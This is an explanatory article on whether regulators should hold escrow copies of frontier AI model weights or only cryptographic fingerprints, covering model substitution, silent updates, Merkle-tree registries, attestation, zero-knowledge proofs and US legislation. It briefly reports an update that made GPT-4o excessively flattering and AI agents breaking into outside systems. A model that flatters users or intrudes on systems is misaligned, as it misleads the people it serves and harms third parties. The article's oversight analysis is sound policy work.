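# Regulator-held escrow copies of frontier model weights

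## What a reference copy is and what problem it answers

A reference copy is a complete copy of an AI model's approved weights that a regulator or other custodian keeps for later comparison or testing. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns input into output. Anyone who holds them can run the model without repeating the training. Proposals for reference copies concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Most developers of these models keep the weights on their own servers and let the public use the models through an app or a programming interface (API).

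Governments already test some frontier models before release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Such a body might test a set of weights in spring and find it acceptable. If the public then uses a service of the same name in autumn, the name alone doesn't show whether the service runs the weights that were tested.

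Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, ask whether the system in service now, at time t1, is the one that the regulator certified at time t0. If it is, the certificate stands. Otherwise, the regulator has to test again. If nobody can tell, the regulator must either re-test on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every use as possibly involving an uncertified system. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, had already imagined users asking whether a prediction really came from the audited model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a scheme for approving frontier models before release, calls it "a significant challenge" to ensure that regulators receive the model that the applicant intends to deploy.

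### Weights, checkpoints and deployed systems

People use the word "model" for several different things, which is part of the difficulty. A developer saves many versions of the weights, called checkpoints, during and after training, and two checkpoints of one model can behave differently. Users interact with a deployed system, which includes the weights, the standing instructions that the provider adds to each conversation, the filters that block misuse, the tools that the model can call and the software that serves it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI system even more broadly, including everything from compilers to the user interface. A reference copy preserves only the weights, so even a perfect match between the stored and served weights would not verify the instructions and filters.

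*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes that providers make after release by where they occur. Some alter the weights, through further training or through quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to make a model cheaper to run. Others alter the surrounding system, such as its filters or the rules that route requests to different models. Others appear only at the surface, as when a company's chatbot and its API behave differently under the same name. The paper argues that current rules apply mainly to the weights, while many of the changes happen elsewhere.

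They also checked whether an outsider could trace a served model back to its published safety evaluation. All nine developers in their sample offered dated or versioned model names, and seven published quantitative safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact snapshot it had evaluated, and no developer gave outsiders a way to verify that the API was serving the evaluated model. One author did the scoring and a second audited the evidence, which was limited to public material. A developer's internal records might well connect the served model to its evaluation. A regulator with the right powers could ask for those records, but it would then be relying on the developer's own account.

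An evaluation can cover more than one version of a model. Abraham and Bucknall note that for some dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported the highest score across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. According to NIST, CAISI also often receives models with reduced or absent safeguards, so that it can measure what they can do without restrictions. If the missing safeguard is a separate filter, the weights are the same as in the public version. If it is refusal behavior trained into the weights, the tested and released files differ, so a regulator that wants a reference copy has to specify which one and would probably need both.

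### Innocent change and deliberate substitution

Most mismatches happen without bad faith. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. OpenAI traced the fault to training that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and it reversed the change within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier could not know whether their findings still held. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the API name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months across ten documented releases. Companies that host other firms' models also introduce variation. Abraham and Bucknall found the same OpenAI open-weight model running at a disclosed 4-bit precision on Together AI and at an undisclosed precision on Groq.

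*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured one case of how much such changes matter to an earlier test result. The study asked language models to decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test over 13 months, with 248,400 calls in all. A year after the first round, the providers had retired two of its four models, and a third was no longer reachable by the same route. The fourth was still available under its old name, but the extra money it awarded to founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. Facchini distinguishes version drift, where a provider changes how it serves a model, from product drift, where it replaces or retires the model behind the name. An outsider who sees only the model's answers cannot always tell which has happened.

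Identifiers that providers supply do not settle the matter either. OpenAI has attached a code called the "system fingerprint" to some API responses, and describes it as identifying the configuration that produced the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes across six model names between March and May 2026, keeping the prompt, account and settings constant. The name with the fewest different codes, a dated snapshot, had 37, and the name with the most had 223. These counts are good evidence that something behind a fixed model name keeps changing. They are weak evidence that the weights are changing, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers, and a new value may reflect only different hardware or serving software.

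Model substitution means serving a model other than the one the regulator evaluated or approved, and a developer could have reasons to do it deliberately. A smaller model costs less to run. A developer might also hide a small improvement to avoid repeating tests, since under the *Certified Safe* scheme any further training would require it to repeat a large representative sample of them. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, considers a developer that trains one model on permitted data, secretly trains it further on its own data, and deploys the second model. Ristea and Mavroudis add a subtler case, in which the provider tunes the changed system to give its old answers to questions an inspector is likely to ask.

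The two kinds of mismatch call for different remedies. Requiring developers to announce updates and give each version its own name would solve much of the problem of innocent changes, without anyone having to store a copy. A stored copy is worth keeping mainly when the regulator cannot take the developer's word.

A reference copy is also useful when there is no mismatch, because providers retire models. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, report a median of 16.4 months from release to retirement across 22 retirements at three providers. The sample leaves out models still in service, so it may understate how long a typical model lasts. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and logs for at least six months, but they observe that neither duty keeps the model itself available.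 A successor is a poor substitute for the retired model. When Ku and Siddiqui compared a retired Llama model with the replacement its host recommended, the two models disagreed on 19 of 50 approve-or-decline decisions, although they had run under somewhat different settings. A developer may still have the weights after retiring a model, but an investigator can query the old model only if somebody has kept them.

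### Two terabytes or 32 bytes

A frontier model is small as a physical object. Take a model with a trillion parameters, each parameter being one of the numbers that make up the weights, and store each at 16 bits:

10¹² parameters × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or about 2 terabytes.

The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a few ordinary drives. Quantised to 4 bits per parameter, they take about half a terabyte. The trillion is illustrative because developers seldom publish the size of their closed models, but a model several times larger would mainly need more drives. Storage space is therefore no serious objection to a reference copy. The small size also explains why theft worries people, since weights that may have cost a fortune to produce can be carried in a bag.

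A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard procedure computes from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. The common SHA-256 procedure produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes, whatever the size of the file, so the hash is smaller than a copy of the weights by a factor of about 60 billion. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash and compare, but nobody can rebuild the weights from it. Ku and Siddiqui used SHA-256 this way to confirm that a data file one of them had supplied was identical to the version on record. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each model deployment by a hash of its contents, and Abraham and Bucknall regard this as proof that the method is practical. The user still depends on the host to report truthfully which files it is running. Attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which software or weights it has loaded, is meant to reduce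 that dependence.

### Who holds what

Escrow is the deposit of an item with a custodian who may use or release it only on agreed conditions. In commercial software escrow, a supplier (the depositor) leaves its source code with an agent (the custodian), and the customer (the beneficiary) receives the code if the supplier goes out of business. The supplier's failure is the release condition, the event that entitles someone to open, run or receive the deposit. With frontier weights, the depositor is the developer and the beneficiary is the regulator, or the public on whose behalf it acts. The release condition might be a serious accident, a well-founded suspicion of model substitution, or a retirement that would otherwise put the model out of reach. The main dispute is over who should be the custodian.

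One option is for the regulator to hold the full weights itself, so that it can examine them without asking anyone. That access is the arrangement's appeal, but it also makes the arrangement weak as escrow, because the regulator is both custodian and beneficiary and no outsider decides whether a release condition has occurred. Bluemke and colleagues call the general difficulty a "copy problem", in which whoever receives information gains control over its use, usually with no technical limit to prevent misuse. Adding an overseer to guard against misuse raises the question of who oversees that overseer.

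The regulator could instead hold only the fingerprint and leave the weights with the developer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists a similar rule among those that rival governments might agree on. Developers would commit all checkpoints cryptographically to an independent body without revealing them. An official list of the fingerprints of approved models is called a hash registry. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different kind of registry, a national one where developers would report a model's size, training compute, architecture and test results. These details help a government know what exists, but two different checkpoints could match the same entry. Fingerprints are also limited, because somebody has to compute the hash of the weights actually in use. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* gives that task to the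 cloud company that hosts the model, and concedes that the method fails when the developer runs the model on its own machines.

The remaining arrangement gives the full copy to a neutral custodian, such as a private escrow agent, or divides control so that no single party can open it. Bluemke and colleagues compare divided control to a safety-deposit box that needs several keys. The digital equivalent is secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties jointly govern a computation, so that a sensitive model runs only when all the required parties approve.

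### Seeing, running and keeping

Under any of these arrangements, the regulator needs some power over the weights, and the powers to see, run and keep them can be granted separately. The power to see the weights lets an inspector read the files, for example to compute a hash or study the model's internal workings. The power to run them lets the inspector put questions to the model and record the answers. The power to keep them lets the regulator, or its chosen custodian, retain a copy after the test is over.

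Seeing a model's weights, running them and keeping a copy are separate kinds of access. An inspector can run a model through an API without seeing its weights. On-premises access, which means inspection or testing at the developer's site with no copy taken away, lets the inspector see and run the weights but not keep them. A custodian can keep an encrypted copy but cannot see or run the weights if someone else has the key. Keeping a copy is the only one of the three that secures the regulator's ability to test the model after the developer has withdrawn or deleted it, and the only one that creates another copy that could be stolen.

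Public discussion seldom makes these distinctions. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST wrote that developers "provide CAISI with models", which could mean giving CAISI access to the models or giving it copies of the weights. Reuters' *Microsoft, xAI and Google will share AI models with US gov't* says developers "hand over" versions of their models, which suggests that they transfer files. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes the same arrangement as early access, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes it as permission to test. NIST's announcement establishes that CAISI evaluates the models, and so can run them or have them run, but not whether its staff see the weights or whether it keeps a copy.

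The newer federal arrangements are also unclear. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

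## The case for a copy in the regulator's hands

The core argument for regulator custody is that a regulator that needs the developer's permission to test a model can lose access when it most needs it. The regulator will most want to run the model again after an accident or during a dispute over whether the developer broke the rules, when the developer has the least reason to help. In the United States, cooperation is voluntary, and *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way that calls for mandatory vetting, objects that a laboratory can withdraw from CAISI's testing at any time. A statute could take away that freedom, but it could not bring back a model that the developer had already deleted.

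Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim "bound" over some period if its identifier, such as a model name or a hash, always leads to a configuration and never to a different one, so that a later party can get back to what the evaluators tested. A model name often comes to refer to a different configuration. A hash doesn't, but it leads nowhere once the last copy of the file is gone. Both conditions can therefore hold only while a copy survives, and then only for the weights. Supporters of regulator custody can fairly ask why that copy's survival should depend on the company whose claims it would be used to test.

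### What the regulator would use it for

Suppose a regulator approves a model in spring, and in autumn researchers discover a new way to get similar models to give instructions for making a pathogen. The regulator needs to run the original weights to check whether the approved model has the same weakness, but it doesn't need its own copy if the developer still has them and lets testers in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that having evaluators work inside a developer could be more secure than giving them remote API access when the tests concern cyberattacks or biological misuse.

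Having its own copy would let the regulator re-test a model privately. Ristea and Mavroudis note that a developer that wants to tune its model to an inspector's questions might infer them from its request logs. Tests on the regulator's own machines would not appear in those logs. They also need no customer account, which matters if the regulator hires outside testers. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage independent evaluation. The regulator could also retrain its copy to remove the refusals and see what the model does without them, rather than having to ask the developer for such a version.

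Investigating an incident depends more heavily on a stored copy, because the developer may have repaired or withdrawn the model before investigators can examine it. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, and a bipartisan coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem. A regulator with a dated copy of every version could have tested each one with the same prompts.

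The weights alone would not have been enough, though. Without the original instructions and filters, an investigator may fail to reproduce what users saw. Abraham and Bucknall add that no provider in their sample discloses in its API responses how it routed a request, so the investigator would also need the provider's logs to know which copy to open. Fixing the random seed makes a given version's answers more repeatable, but only a stored copy ensures that the version is still available if the provider stops serving it. Once the developer has changed or deleted the model, the investigator needs the weights, and often the rest of the system too.

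To enforce a rule, the regulator has to prove both that the configuration it examined had the forbidden property and that the public was using that configuration, which Ristea and Mavroudis treat as separate questions. A copy helps mainly with the first, because an expert for either side can repeat the test years later. A hash does part of this job more cheaply. If the regulator recorded the hash at approval and the law requires the developer to keep the file, the regulator can demand the file later and check it against the hash. But this leaves the evidence with the developer under investigation, which might prefer the penalty for losing the file to a heavy penalty for what its model did.

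Preserving the evidence requires keeping a copy of the weights themselves outside the developer's control. The regulator could hold that copy, but storing the main exhibit against a company it is accusing would invite suspicion. The regulator would at least want the developer to countersign the hash on the day of deposit.

Software escrow is usually meant to keep a service running after its developer fails. For a model, that requires the weights, the serving code, suitable hardware and the legal right to use all of it. A hospital that had built a service on a model would want this protection, but it is a weak reason to choose a regulator as custodian, because the hospital needs somebody to run the model and regulators don't normally run commercial services. The regulator's own interest is narrower. If a bankrupt developer's staff have left and customers are still running the model, a regulator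 with a copy can examine it when something goes wrong. Having a copy would not stop a liquidator from selling the original to a buyer the regulator distrusted.

### Comparing the live service with the original

The remaining use of a held copy is to check that the public is being served the model the regulator approved. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* makes the most developed argument that this check requires a held copy, although the paper is about training data. Developers who took data from the trust it proposes would promise to train on no other data, and the trust would need a way to check that they had kept that promise.

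Much of the checking happens before release. The developer gives the trust an encrypted series of checkpoints, from the random starting weights W₀ to the finished weights W_T, with a record of the data used between checkpoints. The trust picks some of these intervals, repeats the training, and checks whether the resulting weights match the developer's within a set tolerance. The procedure is expensive, and according to the paper, nobody has yet found a way of choosing the intervals that carries a formal security guarantee. Encryption gives only limited protection, because the trust or a verifier it hires has to decrypt the weights to repeat the training. But if a developer has completed this process, the trust already has W_T by the time the model is ready to deploy.

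The developer could still deploy something else, and if it uses its own hardware, there is no cloud company to compare hashes. The trust then has to judge from outside, and the paper's answer is to query the public service and compare its responses with those of the stored weights. The trust sends a secret set of inputs, preferably ones unlike the training data, and compares the probabilities that the two models give to possible continuations. In a simple version of the test, for an input x and a possible next word y, the trust would calculate

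log p_stored(y given x) − log p_served(y given x)

and accept the service only if the difference stayed close to zero across all the inputs. If the stored model gave some word a probability of 0.30 and the served model gave it 0.12, the difference in natural logarithms would be about 0.92. Identical weights would give zero, apart from small discrepancies that hardware and serving software can introduce. Secrecy keeps the developer from preparing for the questions. The preference for unusual inputs rests on a single source that the paper cites as "some evidence" that distinct models diverge on them.

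Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar see little that the trust could do to verify the deployed model if only the developer has W_T, and they call this a limitation of their proposal. This is the strongest passage in print for the view that a regulator needs more than documents and promises.

The argument's strength depends partly on whether comparing outputs can distinguish similar models, which researchers have since tested. It also depends on whether developers are honest about deliberately distorting their models' outputs. They may add noise or a watermark to make a model harder to copy. The paper proposes that they disclose the method, which it describes as a small burden. But a dishonest developer could overstate the noise to get a looser tolerance in the comparison.

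The argument also does not establish that a regulator should be the custodian. The comparison requires a working copy that the developer cannot alter. A neutral custodian could run it as well as a regulator could, and the paper itself would allow trusted third parties to do the training checks. An inspector could even use the developer's own stored file after confirming its hash on site. The regulator needs to hold a copy only if no other custodian exists and the developer either refuses entry or no longer has the file.

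### A bill with a power to demand weights

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill in the US Congress, would give a federal department the power to obtain weights. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It covers any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the 2 × 10²⁵ that Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives for GPT-4. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

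The Secretary would have to set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy within 90 days of the bill's enactment. Developers of covered systems would have to take part and provide, "on request", the materials and information the program needs. These could include the system's code, training data, weights, "interface engine or other implementation", and details of its training and architecture. Such materials go beyond a reference copy and come closer to what an incident investigator would need. Nobody could deploy a covered system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying, and each day of violation would cost at least $1 million.

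The ban on deployment does not apply to a developer that participates in the program and hands over what the Secretary asks for. Nothing in the text makes deployment depend on the test results, so the ban is not an approval requirement. The program would test systems, partly in classified conditions, report the risks to the developer, and advise Congress on a permanent system of oversight, with options that could include nationalisation. Because the program would not approve a particular version of a model, there would be no approved weights to use as a reference. The Secretary could ask for the weights of the released version and later for those of an update, but would not have to.

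The bill also has no rules on storing, returning or deleting the weights, or on which staff may run them and for what purposes. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill has no provision for weights the department still held. A Secretary who wanted to keep them might argue that the program needs them to update its advice to Congress, which it must do at least once a year. A developer could answer that a duty to supply materials for testing ends with the testing, and could also raise constitutional objections. S. 2938 therefore contains a power to demand weights for evaluation, but it lacks the defined custodian and release conditions that an escrow scheme would need.

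The bill's supporters have paid little attention to custody. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website that gives its author's own views, calls the bill "an exciting step" and finds only "a handful of small issues". The author welcomes the requirement that developers disclose essentially everything about a system before deploying it, but also wants disclosure before training begins and before a company uses a system internally, and a plan for verifying what happens in other countries. The bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so internal use would not count as deployment. The post does not discuss how the Department of Energy would store or protect what it received.

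Senator Marsha Blackburn joined as a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her seat on the Commerce Committee, which has the bill, might help it get a hearing there, but industry opposition might still stop it. In September, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The prospects looked poor because House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and President Trump was dismissing the danger as a hoax. The bill was still a proposal in mid-September 2026.

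### Who has proposed keeping a copy

There are few detailed proposals for a regulator to keep frontier weights. The closest is the data trust proposed by Chan and his co-authors. Unlike a regulator, it would have a board of trustees independent enough of government to resist political pressure, with central banks as the model. The co-authors worry, among other things, that a government might push the trust to supply data for an intelligence-service model against the trust's own judgement about privacy. They also treat possession of the final weights as a by-product of the training checks, and their passage on comparing models does not specify how long the weights would be kept or limit their use. Anyone who cites the paper to support escrow with a ministry is using its technical argument but leaving out its case for independence from government.

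Other schemes would give the regulator access to the weights but not a copy. *Certified Safe* proposes an approval agency with full "white-box" access to the trained model, so the agency could examine the weights as well as the model's answers. The agency would then issue a deployment card that lists the permitted uses and may set security requirements for the places that house or serve the model. This arrangement assumes that the weights stay at those places. Requiring a copy to be deposited with the agency would be a small addition, but the scheme as described does not include it.

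An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, went further than S. 2938 by proposing an office in the Department of Commerce that could prohibit a model's deployment after a review of up to 90 days. The office could request any additional materials it considered necessary, which presumably could have included weights, though the bill did not list them. The maximum fine was $1 million a day, which is the minimum under S. 2938. The bill also told the office to set procedures for protecting proprietary information, which S. 2938 does not. But it did not provide for holding weights after the review, and it is now defunct.

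Plans for international bodies show a similar pattern. Belfield expects that independent testers will need structured access to models, "and perhaps the weights themselves". He also proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would develop safety standards, monitor and inspect, and promote research and shared benefits. Its inspectors might one day run tests inside data centres. The agency's tasks do not include storing the models of member states' companies, and a state that would admit inspectors might well be unwilling to hand over model weights.

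A draft House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan relies on private auditors. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), it would require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and undergo audits by independent verification organisations, which the Department of Commerce would oversee. The reported terms do not require developers to deposit weights.

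Turning one of these access powers into lasting custody would require writing most of the rules from scratch. The rule for updates may be the hardest, because a copy of the spring version is of limited use if the service has changed twice by autumn. Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers for disclosure or a new evaluation: a change in capability, a drift in behavior, or a change to a component of the system. The same triggers could determine when a developer should deposit a new copy. Funding would also be difficult, because Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers that too little even for reliable testing, and guarding the weights against theft would add to the cost.

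The next chance to enact such rules may be a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026. The bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Reuters reporting relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models, but the negotiators had not agreed on who would run the tests and had not published any text.

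## The case for keeping only a fingerprint

A regulator could avoid the problems of storing frontier weights by leaving them with the developer and keeping only a hash of the version it tested. The law would require the developer to preserve the tested file for a set number of years. It would also give inspectors the right to visit the developer, hash the file again and test the model on the spot.

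The main advantage is security. Each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target, but a thief couldn't run a model from its hashes, so several governments could hold the same hashes without making theft of the weights more likely. Developers would also have less reason to resist, since they wouldn't have to hand over their most valuable trade secret. Updates would be much easier to store. If a developer changed a two-terabyte model every week for a year, a regulator that wanted every version would need 104 terabytes of deposits, or 52 hashes totaling 1,664 bytes.

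The developer keeps the weights file, which may be used as evidence against it, so the regulator needs some way to check that the file still exists and that the developer is running it for public users.

### How a file becomes a registered fingerprint

A single hash of the whole file would be enough to identify it. A regulator may also want to check parts of the file without reading all of it, which requires a slightly more complex procedure that uses standard computer security tools.

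The procedure starts with a fixed format, because software can save the same weights in many ways. Weights are a long series of numbers arranged in blocks. One program might put the blocks in a different order, split them across more files or add the date, and any of these changes would give the same model a different hash. The rules therefore have to specify the order of the blocks, the numerical precision and the order of the bytes within each number, and exclude incidental information such as dates.

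The developer then cuts the file into chunks. For a file of 2 terabytes and chunks of 64 megabytes:

(2 × 10¹² bytes) ÷ (64 × 10⁶ bytes) = 31,250 chunks.

Next, it hashes each chunk with SHA-256, which gives 31,250 hashes of 32 bytes each, or one megabyte. It joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 15,625. It repeats this until only one hash remains, using a fixed rule for any unpaired hash. This takes 15 rounds, because 31,250 lies between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768). This structure is called a Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, and the last hash is its root. Changing one bit of any chunk changes that chunk's hash and every hash computed from it, including the root. The regulator needs to keep only the 32-byte root.

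An inspector who has only the root can use the tree to check one chunk at a time. Suppose the inspector asks for chunk 20,000. The developer sends the chunk and the hash of its neighbour, then the hash beside that pair, and so on up the tree, for a total of 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. The inspector hashes the chunk and combines the result with each of the 15 hashes in turn. If the final result equals the registered root, the chunk is genuine. To pass off a false chunk, the developer would have to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody is known to have done that.

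The developer signs the root with a private key that only it holds. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes the usual standard for such signatures, which is that someone who has seen many signed messages still cannot produce a valid signature for a new one. The developer therefore cannot plausibly claim later that the root came from somebody else. The regulator adds its own signature and the date, and enters the root in the registry together with the file format, the chunk size and a reference to the evaluation report.

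This scheme fails if the regulator registers the hash of a file it did not test. A regulator that tests a model through an API and accepts a hash by email has only the developer's word that the hash came from the tested model. An inspector needs to hash the file and then load those same chunks onto the machine that runs the tests, which requires on-premises access on the day of the evaluation.

Anyone who obtained a stolen file could also use a published hash to confirm that it was genuine, which would raise its price. Cryptographers avoid this with a commitment, a sealed record that its maker can open later. Balan and colleagues list the two properties it needs: it must reveal nothing about its contents, and its maker must be unable to open it to a different value. A simple way to build one is to hash the root together with a long random number that the developer shares only with the regulator.

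### Checking that the developer still has the file

A duty to keep the weights means little if nobody checks the file until after an accident. The Merkle tree lets the regulator check remotely by picking chunk numbers at random and requiring the developer to return each chunk with its 15 hashes within a set time. The developer has to send the chunk itself because otherwise it could delete the weights, keep the one megabyte of chunk hashes and keep answering correctly indefinitely.

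If 1% of the chunks are missing, each random request has a 99% chance of landing on a chunk that survives. The chance that n requests all miss the loss is 0.99ⁿ. To bring this down to 1%, the regulator needs

n = ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2,

so about 459 requests would reveal the loss with 99% probability. They involve about 29 gigabytes of data, or 1.5% of the file. Larger losses come to light sooner. If a tenth of the file were gone, 44 requests would be enough, and a developer that had deleted everything would fail the first one. Small losses are much harder to find. A single missing chunk would escape 459 requests more than 98% of the time, so random sampling is good evidence that the developer has kept the model in substance but cannot show that the file is complete.

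As a side effect, remote sampling also gradually gives the regulator the weights. With 459 fresh random requests a month, the regulator would have received half of the chunks within four years. Unless it reliably deleted them, it would build up the kind of copy that keeping only a fingerprint is meant to avoid.

The regulator can get around this by computing extra hashes on the day of registration, while the inspector's own machine has access to the file. Each hash covers a different secret random number followed by the whole file. The regulator keeps the numbers and the hashes. Each month it reveals one number, and the developer has to compute the matching hash. The developer cannot do this in advance, and even one missing chunk would make the hash wrong. Ten years of monthly checks would need 120 numbers and 120 hashes, which take up less than 8 kilobytes if each is 32 bytes long. At a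 reading speed of one gigabyte per second, each check would take the developer about 33 minutes. An inspector on the premises can rehash the whole file in the same time, so sampling is useful mainly when a visit is impractical.

A monthly check would expose a deletion within a month, but the model would still be gone. The law could discourage deletion by requiring backups at two sites, or by letting a court presume that a missing model had the fault the regulator alleged. These rules would probably deter a large company that expected to stay in business, but they would do much less to deter one close to bankruptcy. Better cryptography wouldn't remove the risk of deletion, which remains the strongest reason for keeping a complete copy somewhere else.

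### Differences that a hash exaggerates or misses

Quantising a model from 16 bits to 4 changes essentially every chunk, and saving it in another file format can do the same. A mismatch therefore shows that two files differ, but not whether the models behave differently. The Merkle tree helps a little, because comparing the hashes of individual chunks shows where the changes are. Retraining only the last few layers of a model, for example, would alter a limited group of chunks. However, a small change in the weights can weaken a model's refusals, so the extent of a change is a poor measure of its danger.

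The usual reply is to register approved variants. Each entry would record the root of the original, the exact conversion procedure and the root of the result. If the procedure always gives the same output for the same input, an inspector can repeat it on site and confirm that the variant came from the approved file. This takes one conversion run and a few hundred bytes of storage, and needs no new technology. Some quantisation methods use sample data or random choices, which the developer would also have to keep. The regulator would also have to decide when a variant needs its own safety tests, because a 4-bit file made from an approved 16-bit file may not be as safe as the original.

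A more serious limitation is that a matching file on disk doesn't show what is running. A developer could load the approved file along with a small add-on file of extra weights, so that the main file matched but the model behaved differently. Regulators of voting and gambling machines also rely on hash checks, but they can open the machine in front of them, whereas a frontier model may run on thousands of processors in several data centres. The regulator could statistically compare the served model's answers with those of the registered weights. Other methods try to link the registered hash directly to the computation that produces an answer.

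### Connecting the hash to the running model

With hardware attestation, the regulator sends the chip a fresh random number, which prevents the developer from replaying an old answer. The protected part of the chip hashes the weights and the serving software as it loads them, then signs these hashes and the random number with a private key stored inside the chip. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and looks up the hash of the weights in the registry. Attestation can also cover an add-on file or a changed filter if the registry includes the approved software.

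Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed using such hardware to show that the deployed weights are the same ones that were evaluated. NVIDIA sells processors with a suitable protected mode, and Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of the technique to be available soon. They doubted, though, that existing chips could withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. An attacker who extracted a chip's private key could sign false statements about what the chip was running. The developer a domestic regulator faces is a weaker opponent than a foreign intelligence service, but it has a large engineering staff and physical control of the chips for years.

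A valid signature also covers only the machine that produced it. Scher and Thiergart describe monitoring every running copy of a model as difficult, because inspectors have to know about all of them. They suggest securing a data centre so that weights cannot leave it, then monitoring it closely. Another option is a separate secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with what the operator had declared. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Attestation adds little computation to each answer, so most of its cost is in building and protecting the equipment. In late 2024, they judged that the great majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research and development.

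Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware. Such a proof shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Here the statement would be that weights with a certain hash, given a certain input, produce a certain answer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a working system. It first converts the model into a circuit, a fixed list of the arithmetic operations that lead to an answer. A setup step then produces a large key for making proofs and a small key for checking them. The developer runs the proving program on the input, keeping the weights W secret, and gets a short proof that contains the answer and H(W), the hash of the weights. Anyone with the small key can check the proof and compare H(W) with the hash attached to the published safety tests.

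The difficulty is that the proofs take a lot of time and storage to make. The largest language model that South and colleagues reported on, a version of nanoGPT, had only 250,000 parameters. A single inference, which produces one word or part of a word, took about 46 minutes to prove, and the proving key took up 219 gigabytes. The proof itself was only 0.7 megabytes and took less than three seconds to verify. They concluded that these limits ruled out frontier models for the time being. More specialised systems are far faster. One of them, zkLLM, also from 2024, can reportedly produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. That is still a long time for one inference by a model much smaller than those at the frontier.

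The regulator could challenge a random sample of answers, so the developer would not have to prove every one. In the approach that South and colleagues call "predict, then prove", users get their answers immediately and the proof follows later. The calculation is the same as for missing chunks. If the developer secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, 459 random challenges would have a 99% chance of exposing it, as long as it could not predict which answers the regulator would pick. Even for the 250,000-parameter model, 459 proofs would take one machine about 15 days, although several machines could share the work. The developer would also have to record any random choices the model made, and the regulator would have to accept small differences because the circuit works with rounded numbers.

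These proofs are also immature. According to Balan and colleagues, standards bodies such as NIST and ISO standardised digital signatures long ago, but as of early 2025 zero-knowledge proofs had no widely adopted standard, partly because researchers kept improving them. No one had yet built a complete chain of proofs from training data to the answers users receive. A registry that relied on one proof system might have to register every model again when a better system appeared. It would also need to ensure that the hash inside the proof and the hash of the stored file referred to the same weights.

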